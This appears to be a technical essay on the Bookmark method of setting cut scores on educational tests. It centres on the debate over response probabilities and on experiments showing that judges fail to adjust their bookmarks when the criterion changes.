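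Methods other than Bookmark also disagree with one another. *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) describes a school district, based on a real case, that used several methods to set three cut scores on a mathematics test. A yes/no Angoff panel put the cut score for the top level at 95 per cent of the marks. The same teachers also sorted their own pupils into levels based on the pupils' work during the year, and the scores of those groups implied a cut score of 77 per cent. The Angoff cut score would have placed 8 per cent of pupils in the top level, compared with 42 per cent under the second.

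Davis-Becker and Buckendahl advise policymakers to give more weight to whichever procedure was carried out better. In this case they thought both cut scores for the top level were probably distorted, in opposite directions, and recommended a score near the middle of the two. They also warn that agreement between two methods supports the reliability of the result, not its validity. The same warning applies to the comparisons that favoured Bookmark, since two panels can share a mistaken idea of the borderline examinee.

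### Satisfied judges

Supporters of Bookmark could also point to surveys of the judges. On the Alaska graduation examination, over 85 per cent of the panel rated the training and organisation good or excellent. According to Lin, 81 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with their group's bookmarks, and 88 per cent said they would defend the cut scores. In Wisconsin, 78 per cent were satisfied with their group's final bookmarks, but satisfaction varied widely between groups. Every judge who answered in tenth-grade mathematics was satisfied, compared with only 47 per cent in tenth-grade science, where another 42 per cent were neutral.

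These figures matter to a state because it needs teachers to accept the cut scores and may have to defend them in public. But they are weak evidence that Bookmark is better than Angoff, because neither survey included an Angoff panel. Buckendahl and colleagues did include an Angoff panel, and its members were about as confident as the Bookmark teachers. Judges who spend several days reaching a decision together may also be inclined to approve of it, whatever the method.

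Another weakness of the early evidence was that the publications and conference papers on Bookmark came mainly from its developers and their colleagues. Lin observed this in her review, which she wrote partly to provide an independent assessment. She judged that the method fully met nine of ten criteria for a defensible procedure. It failed the tenth because it lacked evidence that its cut scores classify pupils correctly, though she noted that other methods lacked this too. Getting that evidence would require following pupils on both sides of the line to see how they did later. Her independent review still had to rely heavily on the developers' studies for data.

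Ferrara and colleagues thought Angoff had more research behind it than any other method. States seem to have chosen Bookmark mainly because it was practical for the tests they had, before anyone had shown that its cut scores were better.

### Use since the boom

By 2007, Bookmark and modified versions of Angoff were the two most popular ways of collecting judgments, according to Engelhard's *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments*. Bookmark also spread to other countries, including Peru, Belgium, Qatar and Israel, and NAEP used an extension of it in 2005.

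It is unclear how many states use the method today. The count of 31 is more than 20 years old, and it did not measure how many of those states would use the method again. South Carolina was still using it in 2017. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction used it for the state's general tests sometime after 2011, and in a final stage judges adjusted the cut scores to fit together across grades. The state chose the yes/no Angoff method for its alternate tests, which are for pupils with significant cognitive disabilities. Few pupils take such tests, which makes calibration harder.

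States still need several cut scores, even though Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. Feldberg notes in *An Experimental Study of Standard Setting Methods for Diagnostic Profiles* that federal rules require states to place pupils in at least three ordered levels.

In 2020 Daniel Lewis, who co-invented Bookmark, and his co-author Robert Cook proposed embedded standard setting, a way to set cut scores without a separate panel meeting. Item writers use the performance level descriptions to write each item for a particular level. After pupils take the test, statisticians calibrate the items and look for the cut score that best separates items written for one level from those written for the next.

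Suppose the writers of our ten-item test meant items 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 for Basic and the other five for Proficient. A cut score between items 6 and 7 puts only item 3 on the wrong side, and any other position puts at least two items there. The statisticians would choose the cut score between items 6 and 7, and the writers would investigate why item 3 was so much easier than they had intended.

This method avoids asking teachers to imagine a borderline pupil's chance of success, and it requires a state to check throughout test design that the items match the level descriptions. Human judgment still determines the result, but people now judge which level each item belongs to, and they do so earlier. If the item writers consistently assign hard items to Basic, the cut score for Proficient will be too high, even if the items separate neatly by level. It is unclear how many states have moved from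 Bookmark to this method. Those that do will still need a response probability, because the cut score falls between item locations.

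## Why are items usually placed at a two-thirds chance of success?

Nothing in item response theory singles out one response probability, and the choice can change who passes. Suppose the judges of our ten-item test put their bookmark on item 7 and the staff follow Lin's convention, so the cut score is the location of item 6.

| Response probability | Amount added to each difficulty | Cut score | Examinees who pass |
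|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (RP50) | 0 | 0.40 | 34% |
| 67% (RP67) | 0.71 | 1.11 | 13% |
| 80% (RP80) | 1.39 | 1.79 | 4% |

In principle, judges cancel out this effect by moving their bookmarks. A judge picturing an examinee with an ability of 1.11 should mark item 9 under RP50, item 7 under RP67 and item 5 under RP80. The cut scores would then be 1.10, 1.11 and 1.09, though they agree this closely only because of where our items happen to fall on the ability scale. If every judge could do this, the choice of response probability would matter no more than the choice between miles and kilometres. But Baldwin notes in *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* (2018) that judges have failed to adjust when given different response probabilities. A panel's choice of value therefore matters, and specialists have argued for each of the three.

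### The mastery argument

The argument for a high response probability is that it fits what people mean when they say someone can do something. If a national report states that pupils with a score of 300 can solve linear equations, most readers will assume that these pupils usually succeed, and would feel misled to learn that half of them fail.

Test theorists had traditionally located an item at the ability that gives a 50 per cent chance of success. In 1982, Bock, Mislevy and Woodson preferred the ability that gives an 80 per cent chance for describing what pupils can do, and called it the item's "mastery threshold". *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* (Kolstad, 2018) quotes the passage.

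Their argument supports a standard above 50 per cent but doesn't explain why it should stop at 80. This is the first complaint made by Kolstad, who spent two decades working on NAEP and the national surveys of adult literacy. If mastery means reliable success, 95 per cent would seem even better. On our test, that would put the easiest item at 1.44, and only 7 per cent of examinees would count as having mastered it.

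### From 80 to 65 to 50

NAEP adopted the 80 per cent standard soon after the 1982 article. Albert Beaton used it to describe what pupils could do at several points on the scale of the 1983–84 reading assessment. He also required each item to discriminate well between those points, and only about half of the reading items qualified.

In the 1986 mathematics assessment, too few items mapped to the top level. A high response probability tends to disqualify the hardest items, because even the strongest pupils don't answer them correctly often enough. Staff at ETS, which ran the assessment, chose 65 per cent, midway between 80 and 50. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, later wanted sample items to illustrate each achievement level. It found few for Advanced at 65 per cent, so it lowered the response probability to 50 per cent.

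The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, which borrowed a set of NAEP reading items and much of NAEP's methodology, kept 80 per cent. State testing programmes often settled on two-thirds, which Kolstad attributes to the ease of explaining two-to-one odds to a panel. The South Carolina Department of Education, however, used RP50 for its 2017 reading panel, so each item's location was its Rasch difficulty.

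NAEP twice lowered the required chance of success because its staff ran short of items for the top level. That is an understandable reason to change a reporting rule, but it has nothing to do with mastery, since whether a pupil has mastered fractions can't depend on how many suitable hard questions the test writers wrote.

### Huynh's derivation

In 1998 Huynh offered a mathematical reason for two-thirds. It starts from an item's information, which for a Rasch item is P(1 − P). Huynh divided this into two parts by multiplying it by the chance of each response:

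- correct response: P × P(1 − P) = P²(1 − P)
- incorrect response: (1 − P) × P(1 − P) = P(1 − P)²

The two parts add up to P(1 − P). Setting the derivative of the first part to zero gives 2P − 3P² = 0, so the first part is greatest at P = 2/3.

| Chance of success (P) | Total information | Part from correct responses | Part from incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.221 | 0.073 | 0.148 |
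| 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 67% | 0.221 | 0.148 | 0.073 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.032 |

For an item with a guessing floor, c, the information is a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P), where a is the item's discrimination. Multiplying by P cancels the P in the denominator. Since a and c are constants, the result is highest when (P − c)²(1 − P) is highest, which is at P = (c + 2)/3. For a four-option question with a floor of 0.25, that is 75 per cent. It is two-thirds only when c is zero, the value that Bookmark's developers use to compute locations.

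The developers used Huynh's result to support RP67. In a passage quoted by Lin, they say they maximise the part of the information that comes from correct responses because that is where examinees "can be expected to have the requisite skills underlying a correct response". That doesn't follow, because information measures how much a response reveals about ability, and a response can reveal a lot about an examinee who lacks the skill. Applying the same procedure to incorrect responses would put every item at a one-third chance of success, as the table shows.

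When there is no guessing, an item's total information is greatest at a 50 per cent chance of success, although Lin describes the item's information as greatest at two-thirds. Kolstad points out that the NAEP technical reports that describe item mapping all acknowledge that total information supports a value nearer to 50 per cent.

Even if we accept the derivation, it favours 67 per cent only slightly. Between 60 and 75 per cent, the part of an item's information that comes from correct responses stays within about 5 per cent of its maximum. On a Rasch scale, moving from 60 to 75 per cent shifts every item by 0.69 logits, nearly as far as moving from RP50 to RP67.

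### Why the derivation fails

Baldwin argues that the formula behind the two-thirds result is wrong. According to Baldwin, correct and incorrect responses carry the same information under the relevant model, so a correct response has no separate amount of information to maximise.

We can check this for the Rasch model. The likelihood is the chance of the response the examinee actually gave, as a function of her ability. If the likelihood has a sharp peak, only a narrow range of abilities fits the evidence well. Statisticians therefore measure information by the curvature of the likelihood's logarithm, meaning its negative second derivative. In the Rasch model, the chance of success P increases with ability at a rate of P(1 − P), which gives the following derivatives.

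| Response | Log-likelihood | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ln P | 1 − P | −P(1 − P) |
| Incorrect | ln(1 − P) | −P | −P(1 − P) |

The first derivatives have opposite signs because a correct response raises the estimate of ability and an incorrect one lowers it. The second derivatives are identical, so the information is P(1 − P) for either response. The two-parameter model multiplies both second derivatives by a², so they remain equal. They differ when an item has a guessing floor, but the developers remove the floor before they apply the two-thirds rule.

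Huynh's P²(1 − P) is therefore the information in a correct response multiplied by how often correct responses occur. This product peaks above 50 per cent because correct responses become more common as P rises past that point, although each one provides less information. Once we know an examinee has answered correctly, there is no reason to multiply by the chance that she would.

Baldwin's broader objection is that the approach uses the wrong likelihood function. The likelihood in the table is for estimating an examinee's ability from her answer to a question, but a Bookmark panel estimates a cut score from where judges place their bookmarks. To show that one response probability is the most informative for that purpose, we would need a model of how judges' errors change with the response probability. RP67 might do well in such a model, perhaps because two-thirds is easy to imagine, but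 Huynh's derivation gives no reason to expect it.

### The case for 50 per cent

Kolstad prefers 50 per cent, partly because total information is greatest there. Baldwin's broader objection applies here too, because this argument also concerns estimating an examinee's ability. Kolstad also reports remarks Mislevy made in 1999, that an examinee's response is hardest to predict from her ability at the same point where it is most informative about that ability. That point is therefore useful for estimating ability, but it is an odd choice for describing what examinees can do.

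Kolstad's stronger arguments are about how a high response probability affects what the public believes. The 1992 literacy survey illustrated its second-lowest level with a task about repairing an appliance. According to the published report, 52 per cent of adults had scores high enough for an 80 per cent chance of success on the task, but the report did not include the percentage who answered it correctly, which was 72. The *New York Times* told its readers that about half of those tested could not answer a question harder than the samples it printed.

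More people answer an item correctly than are above its location, because many people below the location still get it right. Item 5 on our test has a difficulty of zero, the average ability of our examinees, so half of them will get it right. But 24 per cent of examinees are above its location under RP67, and 8 per cent under RP80. The National Academies' *Measuring Literacy* (2005) describes a long debate over whether the 80 per cent rule made the literacy survey's cut scores too high and so underestimated how well American adults could read.

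A defender of RP80 could reply that the newspaper misread a sound statistic. The survey measured how many adults could do the task reliably, and an adult with a 60 per cent chance of following repair instructions arguably can't. Printing both percentages would have prevented the mistake. This is fair, but it implies that "52 per cent can do this task" is misleading unless the reader also knows the response probability.

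Kolstad also shows that raising the response probability is equivalent to lowering everyone's score. If x is the amount added to an item's difficulty, then:

θ − (b + x) = (θ − x) − b

On the literacy survey's scale for documents, such as forms and tables, raising the required chance of success from 50 to 65 per cent had the same effect as taking 17 to 20 points from every adult. Each reporting level was 50 points wide. Kolstad thinks no audience would accept a deduction from people's scores, yet nobody has complained about moving the items. The choice is large enough to need a justification, but the equivalence doesn't prove that 50 per cent is right, since someone who started from RP65 could describe RP50 as adding points to everyone's score.

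### The scalogram argument

Kolstad's most original argument, based on Guttman's ideal pattern of answers, is that an examinee can have mastered the material at her level even if she has only a 50% chance of correctly answering an item located there.

Suppose an examinee scores six out of ten on our test. In the ideal pattern, she answers items 1 to 6 correctly and misses the rest. If she instead answers items 1 to 5 correctly but misses item 6, she must have answered one of the harder items, 7 to 10, correctly to score six. Kolstad concludes that missing item 6 doesn't show a lack of mastery, because the examinee has replaced it with an item at least as difficult.

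He then asks how likely an examinee is to answer the last correct item in an ideal pattern, given the ability the pattern implies. He and others calculated this for every possible ideal pattern in three national surveys. The average probability was close to 50 per cent in each survey. It was 51 per cent on the prose scale of the adult literacy survey, which had almost no multiple-choice items.

On our test, a score of six implies an ability of 0.76, which gives a 59 per cent chance of success on item 6. The chance is only 29 per cent on item 1 for a score of one, but 79 per cent on item 9 for a score of nine. The average over scores from one to nine is 55 per cent. Our test is very short, which exaggerates the differences, but Kolstad acknowledges the same tendency. He notes that placing items by their ideal patterns, instead of by a fixed response probability, would make the standard less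 strict for easy items and stricter for hard ones. The scalogram argument therefore supports 50 per cent best in the middle of a scale, but many of the disputed cut scores, such as NAEP's Advanced, are near the top.

Getting a harder item right makes up for missing an easier one only if both measure the same ability. Kolstad accepts this, and argues that national surveys are meant to measure underlying proficiency, not mastery of particular items. This is reasonable for a survey, but a Bookmark judge considers the content of each page and decides whether a borderline pupil should know it. If the missed item is about fractions and the harder one is about angles, she may not think that getting the second right makes up for missing the first.

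### What judges will accept, and what the test is for

Judges tend to dislike using a 50 per cent chance of success. Kolstad reports that many people who use test results take a 50 per cent success rate to mean guessing, and find it confusing to call someone who fails half the time proficient. He thinks this is why 65 per cent has lasted in NAEP and state programmes since the 1980s despite its technical weaknesses. He offers the scalogram argument as a way to explain 50 per cent to panels, but reports no trial of it with judges.

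This resistance is a practical reason to prefer RP67, because a judge who thinks a 50 per cent chance means ignorance can't sensibly use that standard to decide where mastery ends. But if judges' intuitions are the reason for choosing RP67, the best evidence for it would come from watching judges work with different values.

Another approach is to choose the response probability according to the purpose of the test. The National Academies recommend considering how confident one wants to be that examinees have mastered the material, along with the test's objectives, how people will use the results and what will follow from them. Kolstad takes this further and argues that some purposes justify a value below 50 per cent. Suppose a government wants to offer literacy classes only to adults who really need them. If it locates a task at a 30 per cent chance of success, every adult below that location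 has more than a 70 per cent chance of failing the task. At 80 per cent, the group below the location would include many adults who usually succeed. (A low value might also suit a danger that requires only one success, such as an AI system that can attempt a harmful task repeatedly.)

Raising the response probability makes us more confident about the people above the cut score and less confident about those below it. Kolstad recognises that choosing a value to suit the test's purpose is hard when the test has several uses, because each could call for a different value. Panels may also use the usual 67 per cent whatever their purpose. *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* describes a Bookmark study whose panel used that figure, although the study was meant to identify poor readers so that researchers could investigate the causes of their difficulties.

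In a Bookmark study, changing the response probability is a poor way to make a standard stricter or more lenient. If judges adjusted perfectly for the change, it would have almost no effect on the cut score. If they don't adjust, the effect is hard for anyone outside the technical staff to see, and Kolstad observes that policy boards rarely notice it. A board that wants to fail fewer people can instead lower the panel's recommended cut score openly and give its reasons.

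### When the booklet itself changes

Under the Rasch model, changing the response probability moves every item by the same amount, so the items in the booklet stay in the same order. In models that let discrimination vary between items, some items move further than others.

An item with low discrimination has a gentle curve, so an examinee needs much more ability to get from a 50 per cent chance to an 80 per cent chance. This is why item 6 on our test moved to eighth place under RP67 when we gave it a discrimination of 0.5. It passes item 7 at a response probability of 57 per cent and item 8 just below 67 per cent, and it is ninth under RP80.

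Kolstad objects to this effect because it sets the strictest standard for the least discriminating questions. In his example, on a scale like NAEP's, raising the response probability from 50 to 65 per cent moves one item from 205 to 226 and another, which discriminates less well, from 235 to 279. A poorly discriminating item provides less information about ability, so he thinks it should count for less in describing what examinees at each level can do. Instead, the higher response probability moves it to a part of the scale where it seems to illustrate advanced performance.

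Reordering is usually modest over a whole booklet. Lin reports a 2004 study in which Beretvas compared the item orders produced by response probabilities of one-half, two-thirds and four-fifths, and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between pairs of orders. If these are rank correlations, items in a 50-page booklet move by a root-mean-square distance of about two pages at 0.99 and about five at 0.93.

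Even a shift of a few pages matters when the items that move are close to the bookmark. With the bookmark on item 7, item 6 comes before it under RP50, so the borderline examinee is expected to master item 6. Under RP67, item 6 comes after the bookmark, and the panel's description of what she can do would leave it out. A judge who switches between the two response probabilities therefore can't keep the same standard just by moving the bookmark a fixed number of pages, because some items will have changed order.

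## Do judges move their bookmarks when the criterion changes?

Suppose a judge thinks the borderline examinee on our ten-item test has an ability of 1.30. To keep to that standard, she should mark item 7 under RP67 and item 9 under RP50. Her cut score under Lin's convention is then almost the same, 1.11 with RP67 and 1.10 with RP50.

If the judge leaves her bookmark on item 7, the cut score under RP50 falls to 0.40. If she moves it one page instead of two, the cut score is still only 0.70, and 24 per cent of examinees pass instead of 13. So she needs to know that a lower response probability calls for a later bookmark, and also have a sense of how quickly the examinee's chances of answering correctly fall from one page to the next.

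Researchers can test whether judges have that sense by giving different groups different response probabilities. If the judges apply a fixed standard, the groups will mark different pages and their cut scores will agree. If the judges ignore the response probability, the groups will mark the same pages, and those given a higher response probability will have higher cut scores.

### The adult literacy experiment

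A committee of the National Academies tested this in July 2004, while choosing new cut scores for the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey. It divided 42 judges, all of whom worked in adult education, among nine tables, and assigned three tables each to RP50, RP67 and RP80. Each table received a booklet and instructions that matched its response probability, and the committee asked the judges not to discuss the instructions with other tables. Richard Patz, one of the developers of Bookmark, trained the judges and led the sessions, so the results are unlikely to be due to inexperienced staff.

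The survey had separate tests of prose (39 items), document (71 items) and quantitative (42 items) literacy. Each table of judges worked on two of the three tests and set cut scores for Basic, Intermediate and Advanced literacy on both. The table below gives the results after three rounds. Each figure comes from eight to ten judges.

| Test and level | Median page (RP50 / RP67 / RP80) | Mean cut score (RP50 / RP67 / RP80) |
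|---|---|---|
| Prose, Basic | 8 / 6 / 6 | 207 / 205 / 236 |
| Prose, Intermediate | 23.5 / 20 / 20 | 271 / 273 / 301 |
| Prose, Advanced | 36.5 / 33 / 32 | 346 / 342 / 357 |
| Documents, Basic | 23 / 12.5 / 13 | 190 / 192 / 215 |
| Documents, Intermediate | 54 / 51 / 43.5 | 230 / 257 / 264 |
| Documents, Advanced | 68 / 70.5 / 64 | 307 / 345 / 333 |
| Quantitative, Basic | 11 / 10.5 / 14 | 241 / 244 / 279 |
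| Quantitative, Intermediate | 26 / 25 / 30 | 289 / 295 / 335 |
| Quantitative, Advanced | 39 / 38 / 39 | 340 / 367 / 384 |

The mean cut score was higher under RP80 than under RP50 in all nine rows. The average difference was 32 points, on a scale where the middle three of the survey's five original levels were each 50 points wide. In six rows the RP80 judges marked earlier pages than the RP50 judges, as they should have, but not early enough to make the cut scores match. On the quantitative test they marked later pages for Basic and Intermediate, when they should have marked earlier ones.

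These differences would have changed the survey's headline findings. The median cut score for Basic quantitative literacy put 25 per cent of adults below Basic under RP50, 29 per cent under RP67 and 52 per cent under RP80.

The committee also analysed the first-round bookmarks, which the judges placed before they had compared marks. Each additional percentage point of response probability raised the cut score by 1.33 points, or 40 points between RP50 and RP80. The bookmarks moved only about two pages earlier over that range. This movement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075), and the data are compatible with anything from no movement to about four pages. The National Academies called this weak evidence that judges understand probability well enough to respond to the instruction.

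### How far they should have moved

The National Academies published each judge's bookmark with its cut score, so we can work out where a consistent judge would have put hers. A judge whose standard for Advanced quantitative literacy is 350 points should mark page 39 under RP50, page 37 or 38 under RP67, and page 30 under RP80. The median bookmarks were on pages 39, 38 and 39, respectively. The first two are consistent with a shared standard of 350, but the median RP80 bookmark was nine pages too late.

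The prose test gave a similar result. The median judge put the Intermediate bookmark on page 20 under both RP67 and RP80, which gave cut scores of 270 and 289 respectively. To set the same standard under RP80 as under RP67, a judge would have had to mark page 12 or 13.

In six of the nine rows, the mean cut scores under RP50 and RP67 are within six points of each other. In the prose rows, this is apparently because the RP50 judges placed their bookmarks two to four pages further into the booklet than the RP67 judges, which was about enough to offset the lower criterion. The RP80 judges placed theirs on nearly the same pages as the RP67 judges. Perhaps judges take both "two times in three" and "four times in five" to mean "usually", but see "half the time" as a different standard. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and RP50 and RP67 did produce quite different cut scores in the other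 three rows.

With only three tables for each response probability, one unusual table can distort a result. On the Advanced quantitative cut score, two tables with identical RP67 instructions finished with medians of 347 and 410. Individual judges varied even more. At one RP67 table, the first-round bookmarks for Intermediate prose ranged from page 7 to page 29. The committee's regression accounted for each judge making several judgments, but not for the influence of tablemates, who discussed the items for two hours before anyone placed a bookmark. Its p-values therefore overstate the certainty of the results.

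Chance differences between tables are still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In September 2004 the committee convened 30 new judges, all using RP67, to set the same cut scores on the 2003 version of the survey. Their median cut scores differed from those of July's RP67 judges by 7 points on average and by 21 at most. Changing both the panel and the test made much less difference than changing the response probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

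### Later and parallel experiments

Williams and Schulz compared RP50 with RP67 in 2005, in work connected with NAEP. Separate groups of judges used the two values, and those using RP67 again tended to set higher cut scores. This is evidence against the idea that judges go wrong only at 80 per cent. In this study and the literacy experiment, judges found a 50 per cent chance hard to work with.

In *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* (2020), Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues randomly assigned content experts to RP67 or RP80 to test whether their judgments were internally consistent, as they would be if they all followed from one standard. The two groups produced substantially different cut scores. Baldwin and colleagues concluded that experts may be unable to make the kind of judgment that Bookmark requires.

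The same five researchers had already tested consistency another way, by varying the difficulty of the ordered item booklet (Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017, *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*). A judge's standard concerns the examinee, so it shouldn't depend on which items the staff choose for the booklet.

We can make two booklets from our ten-item test, an easy one with items 1 to 7 and a hard one with items 4 to 10. Under RP67, a judge with a standard of 1.30 marks item 7 in both, which is on page 7 of the easy booklet and page 4 of the hard one. Her cut score is 1.11 either way. A judge who instead feels that the bookmark belongs a little past the middle might mark page 5 in both. Her cut score would be 0.41 with the easy booklet and 1.41 with the hard one, a difference of one logit.

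Clauser and colleagues found substantial, systematic differences between the cut scores from easier and harder booklets. This is arguably more worrying than a failure to adjust to the response probability, because an agency can use the same response probability for every panel, but the difficulty of its booklets will vary by year and subject.

### What perfectly consistent judges would produce

Even a judge who understood the criterion perfectly would usually get slightly different cut scores under two response probabilities. A bookmark can only put the cut score at the location of an item, so no single judge's cut score can fall within a difficulty gap, the distance between two neighbouring items. Changing the response probability moves the items and therefore the gaps.

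Wyse calculated the size of this effect in 2011, using bookmarks from two state panels that had worked under RP50. One panel of 14 judges had set two cut scores on a 35-item fifth-grade science test, scaled with the Rasch model. The other, with 15 judges, had set three cut scores on a 70-item eleventh-grade reading test, scaled with the three-parameter model. Wyse treated each judge's final cut score as the judge's true standard and calculated what the cut score would become under RP67 if the judge applied the new criterion without error.

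Every cut score was lower under RP67. On the science test, the panel's median for the lower cut score dropped from 0.26 to 0.17, which put 6.6 per cent more students at or above it. With the panel's mean instead of its median, the figure was 8 per cent. The changes on the reading test were about 2 per cent or less, but even that could matter to a school if the state uses the cut score to hold it accountable.

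A higher response probability can lower the cut score. Wyse's explanation is that the second response probability always gives the lower cut score, whether the change is up or down. We can see why on our test. Suppose a judge's cut score under RP50 is 1.10, the location of item 8, and we treat this as her exact standard. Under RP67, item 6 is at 1.11, just above her standard, so the last item she can accept is item 5, and her cut score falls to 0.71. If she instead starts with a cut score of 1.11 under RP67 and we change to RP50, the last item she can accept is item 8, at 1.10, so her cut score falls by 0.01.

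The cut score falls whichever way the criterion changes because Bookmark rounds a judge's standard down to the nearest item she accepts. We assumed that her first cut score was exactly her standard, so rounding could lower only the second. If the staff used the location of the marked item, as Ahn and Ahn do, they would round up instead, and the second cut score would be higher. The direction of the effect therefore comes from how staff convert the bookmark to a cut score, and is not evidence of how lenient judges become when the criterion changes.

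A longer booklet doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The reading test had twice as many items as the science test, but its largest gap was wider. When items vary in discrimination and guessing, changing the response probability also changes the size of the gaps. One reading judge had a gap of 0.004 above her lowest cut score under RP50. Under RP67 the corresponding gap was 0.70, and her cut score fell by 0.30.

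Gaps in difficulty between adjacent items can explain some of the differences in the literacy experiment. On the quantitative test under RP50, the item on page 38 was located at 323 points and the next item at 351. A judge with a standard of 350 would therefore get a cut score of 323, which was the RP50 median for Advanced. The RP67 median was 351.5. Judges with almost the same standard could have produced both medians, even though they differ by 28.5 points.

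But gaps can't explain why cut scores were generally higher under higher response probabilities. Separate groups used the different values in the experiments, so neither value came second. Rounding would lower both groups' cut scores by part of a gap, but it wouldn't generally leave one group's higher than the other's. The effect was also much larger than any in Wyse's calculation. The share of adults below Basic on the quantitative test rose by 26 percentage points between RP50 and RP80. Wyse suggested asking the same judges to set cut scores under two response probabilities, which would remove differences between groups, but judges might remember their first bookmark and feel bound to stay near it.

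### Why judges fail to adjust

The developers of Bookmark recognised in 2001 that they didn't know how judges used the response probability. One question they left open was whether judges already have their own idea of mastery and apply the same probability whatever their instructions. A judge like this would mark the same items under RP50 and RP80, so her cut score would be higher under RP80. Other habits would have the same effect, but some of them should lead to different results when the booklet gets harder.

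| How the judge works | Higher response probability | Harder booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the stated probability correctly | Cut score about the same | Cut score about the same |
| Applies her own idea of mastery | Cut score rises | Cut score about the same |
| Moves the right way, but too little | Cut score rises somewhat | Cut score about the same |
| Chooses a place in the booklet | Cut score rises | Cut score rises |

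The booklet experiment by Clauser and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. The difficulty of the booklet made a systematic difference, which it would not have done if judges merely used their own idea of mastery or moved their bookmarks too little when the response probability changed. An item's position or the items around it therefore probably influence judges. They may expect the borderline examinee to get about halfway through any booklet, or a moderately hard item may look easy after several harder ones. Either would make the cut score depend on the booklet.

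Position can't be the whole explanation, because some judges in the literacy experiment responded to the response probability. On the documents test, the RP50 judges put their Basic bookmarks about ten pages later than the others, and the mean cut scores under RP50 and RP67 were almost identical. It seems most likely that judges start with a rough sense of where the bookmark belongs and then adjust it for the stated probability, usually by too little.

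Judges may also interpret the probability differently. *A Further Trial of a Bookmark Approach to Grading Objective Tests* (2005), from the English exam board AQA, describes a trial on a science module for pupils of about 16. In this trial and an earlier one, different judges reached different results. AQA suggests that they may not have understood a 67 per cent probability of success at each grade in the same way. One judge might picture a typical pupil with that grade and another the weakest.

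The instructions in the literacy experiment could have caused the same confusion. The National Academies first told judges to identify the items that "adults with Basic Literacy skills" should answer correctly at the stated rate. The instructions didn't mention the least literate adult who meets the standard, the one who matters, until a few sentences later. A judge who kept the typical Basic adult in mind would put her bookmark too late under every response probability. That would raise all the cut scores, but wouldn't by itself explain why they differed between groups.

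More training might help. The committee scheduled ten minutes for each group of tables to learn about its own response probability, after a morning of general instruction and shortly before the first bookmarks. That is little time to learn how much further into a booklet an examinee gets when the required chance of success falls from 80 to 50 per cent. A trainer could show judges how one examinee's chances decline over the pages, as we did with our ten items. But a judge who can read an examinee's chances from a chart no longer has to estimate them, and by choosing which examinee to follow, she would be choosing the cut score directly.

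### Do the judges understand it after all?

The best evidence that judges understand the criterion is a questionnaire from the literacy experiment. The National Academies asked the judges whether they would have put their bookmarks earlier or later under each of the other response probabilities. Of the 37 who answered, 27 showed a correct understanding. This is good evidence that most judges knew which way to move their bookmarks, but it doesn't show that they knew how far, and the bookmarks they placed suggest that they didn't.

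In addition, 94 per cent of judges were satisfied or very satisfied with their table's cut scores. But they worked under three response probabilities that led to very different cut scores, so we can't tell from their satisfaction which of those cut scores, if any, was right.

Bookmark's developers, quoted by the National Academies, argued that a judge's failure to understand the response probability does not invalidate her cut score, any more than ignorance of item response theory invalidates someone's interpretation of a test score. The comparison is poor because the judge's bookmark is used to calculate the cut score, while someone interpreting a test score had no part in calculating it. The conversion formula assumes that the judge had a particular probability in mind when she placed her bookmark, and it gives the wrong ability if she had a different one in mind.

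The committee concluded that judges' difficulty with the response probability wasn't enough reason to discredit the method, citing well-qualified judges, clear instructions and careful procedures. These are reasons to trust that the staff ran the meeting properly, but they also make the judges' difficulty harder to dismiss. If the panel had been careless, a better-run one might have adjusted correctly.

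The committee then had to choose a response probability, and the experiment gave it no reason to prefer one. It adopted RP67 because the developers recommended it and most panels used it, and left out July's RP50 and RP80 judgments when it calculated the final cut scores. It thought an 80 per cent criterion would suit a licensing examination, where one wants to be sure that each person has mastered the material, but the literacy survey reported no individual scores.

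### What a bookmark measures

The experiments don't support the idea that a bookmark measures a standard the judge already has in mind, with the response probability changing only how that standard is expressed. Baldwin argues in his 2018 article that judges who can't adjust their bookmarks when the response probability changes are probably not doing the task the method requires.

A bookmark is still informative. When two judges use the same booklet and response probability, the one who marks page 30 requires more of the borderline examinee than the one who marks page 20. Their discussion of why an item is hard may also be useful, whatever probability they have in mind. But we can't safely treat the resulting ability level as the judges' own belief about the borderline examinee. The literacy judges who set the mean Basic cut score at 244 on the quantitative test didn't necessarily have a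 lower standard than those who set it at 279, because the staff had assigned RP67 to the first group and RP80 to the second.

Using RP67 for every panel would make cut scores easier to compare, but it would make them a better measure of what the judges believe only if 67 per cent were the probability that judges naturally have in mind. The mathematical argument for RP67 doesn't support that assumption, because it concerns examinees' answers. Close agreement between panels that use the same value, such as the committee's July and September panels, doesn't support it either, because both panels could be wrong by the same amount.

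An agency could check how much its cut score depends on the response probability by having some tables of judges use a second value, as the committee did. This requires little more than an extra set of booklets and some separate training. It would also reflect the uncertainty better than the usual standard error does. For the Basic quantitative cut score under RP80, the standard error was only 3.8 points, but the judges who used RP67 set a cut score 36 points lower.

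## What happens when judges disagree with the order of the items?

A judge can express her standard with a single bookmark only if she agrees with the booklet's order of difficulty. Judges often disagree with that order, and specialists call this disagreement item disordinality.

Suppose a judge working through our ten-item test decides that the borderline examinee should master items 1 to 5 and item 7, but not item 6 or anything after item 7. No single bookmark can separate the items she includes from the ones she leaves out. Under the usual instruction, she marks the first item that she thinks the borderline examinee has less than a 67 per cent chance of answering correctly. She therefore marks item 6, and the cut score is the location of item 5, 0.71. AQA's *Awarding Objective Test Papers* (2008) describes trials in which judges instead marked the last item they expected the borderline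 examinee to get right. Under that instruction she marks item 7, and the cut score is its location, 1.41. The two instructions give the same cut score for a judge who accepts the order, but for this judge 24 per cent of examinees pass under the first and 8 per cent under the second.

No single ability fits all her judgments, so the staff can't resolve the conflict by looking for one. Under the Rasch model, anyone with a 67 per cent chance of success on item 7 has a 73 per cent chance on item 6. An Angoff judge could express the same opinions by giving item 6 a low rating and item 7 a high one.

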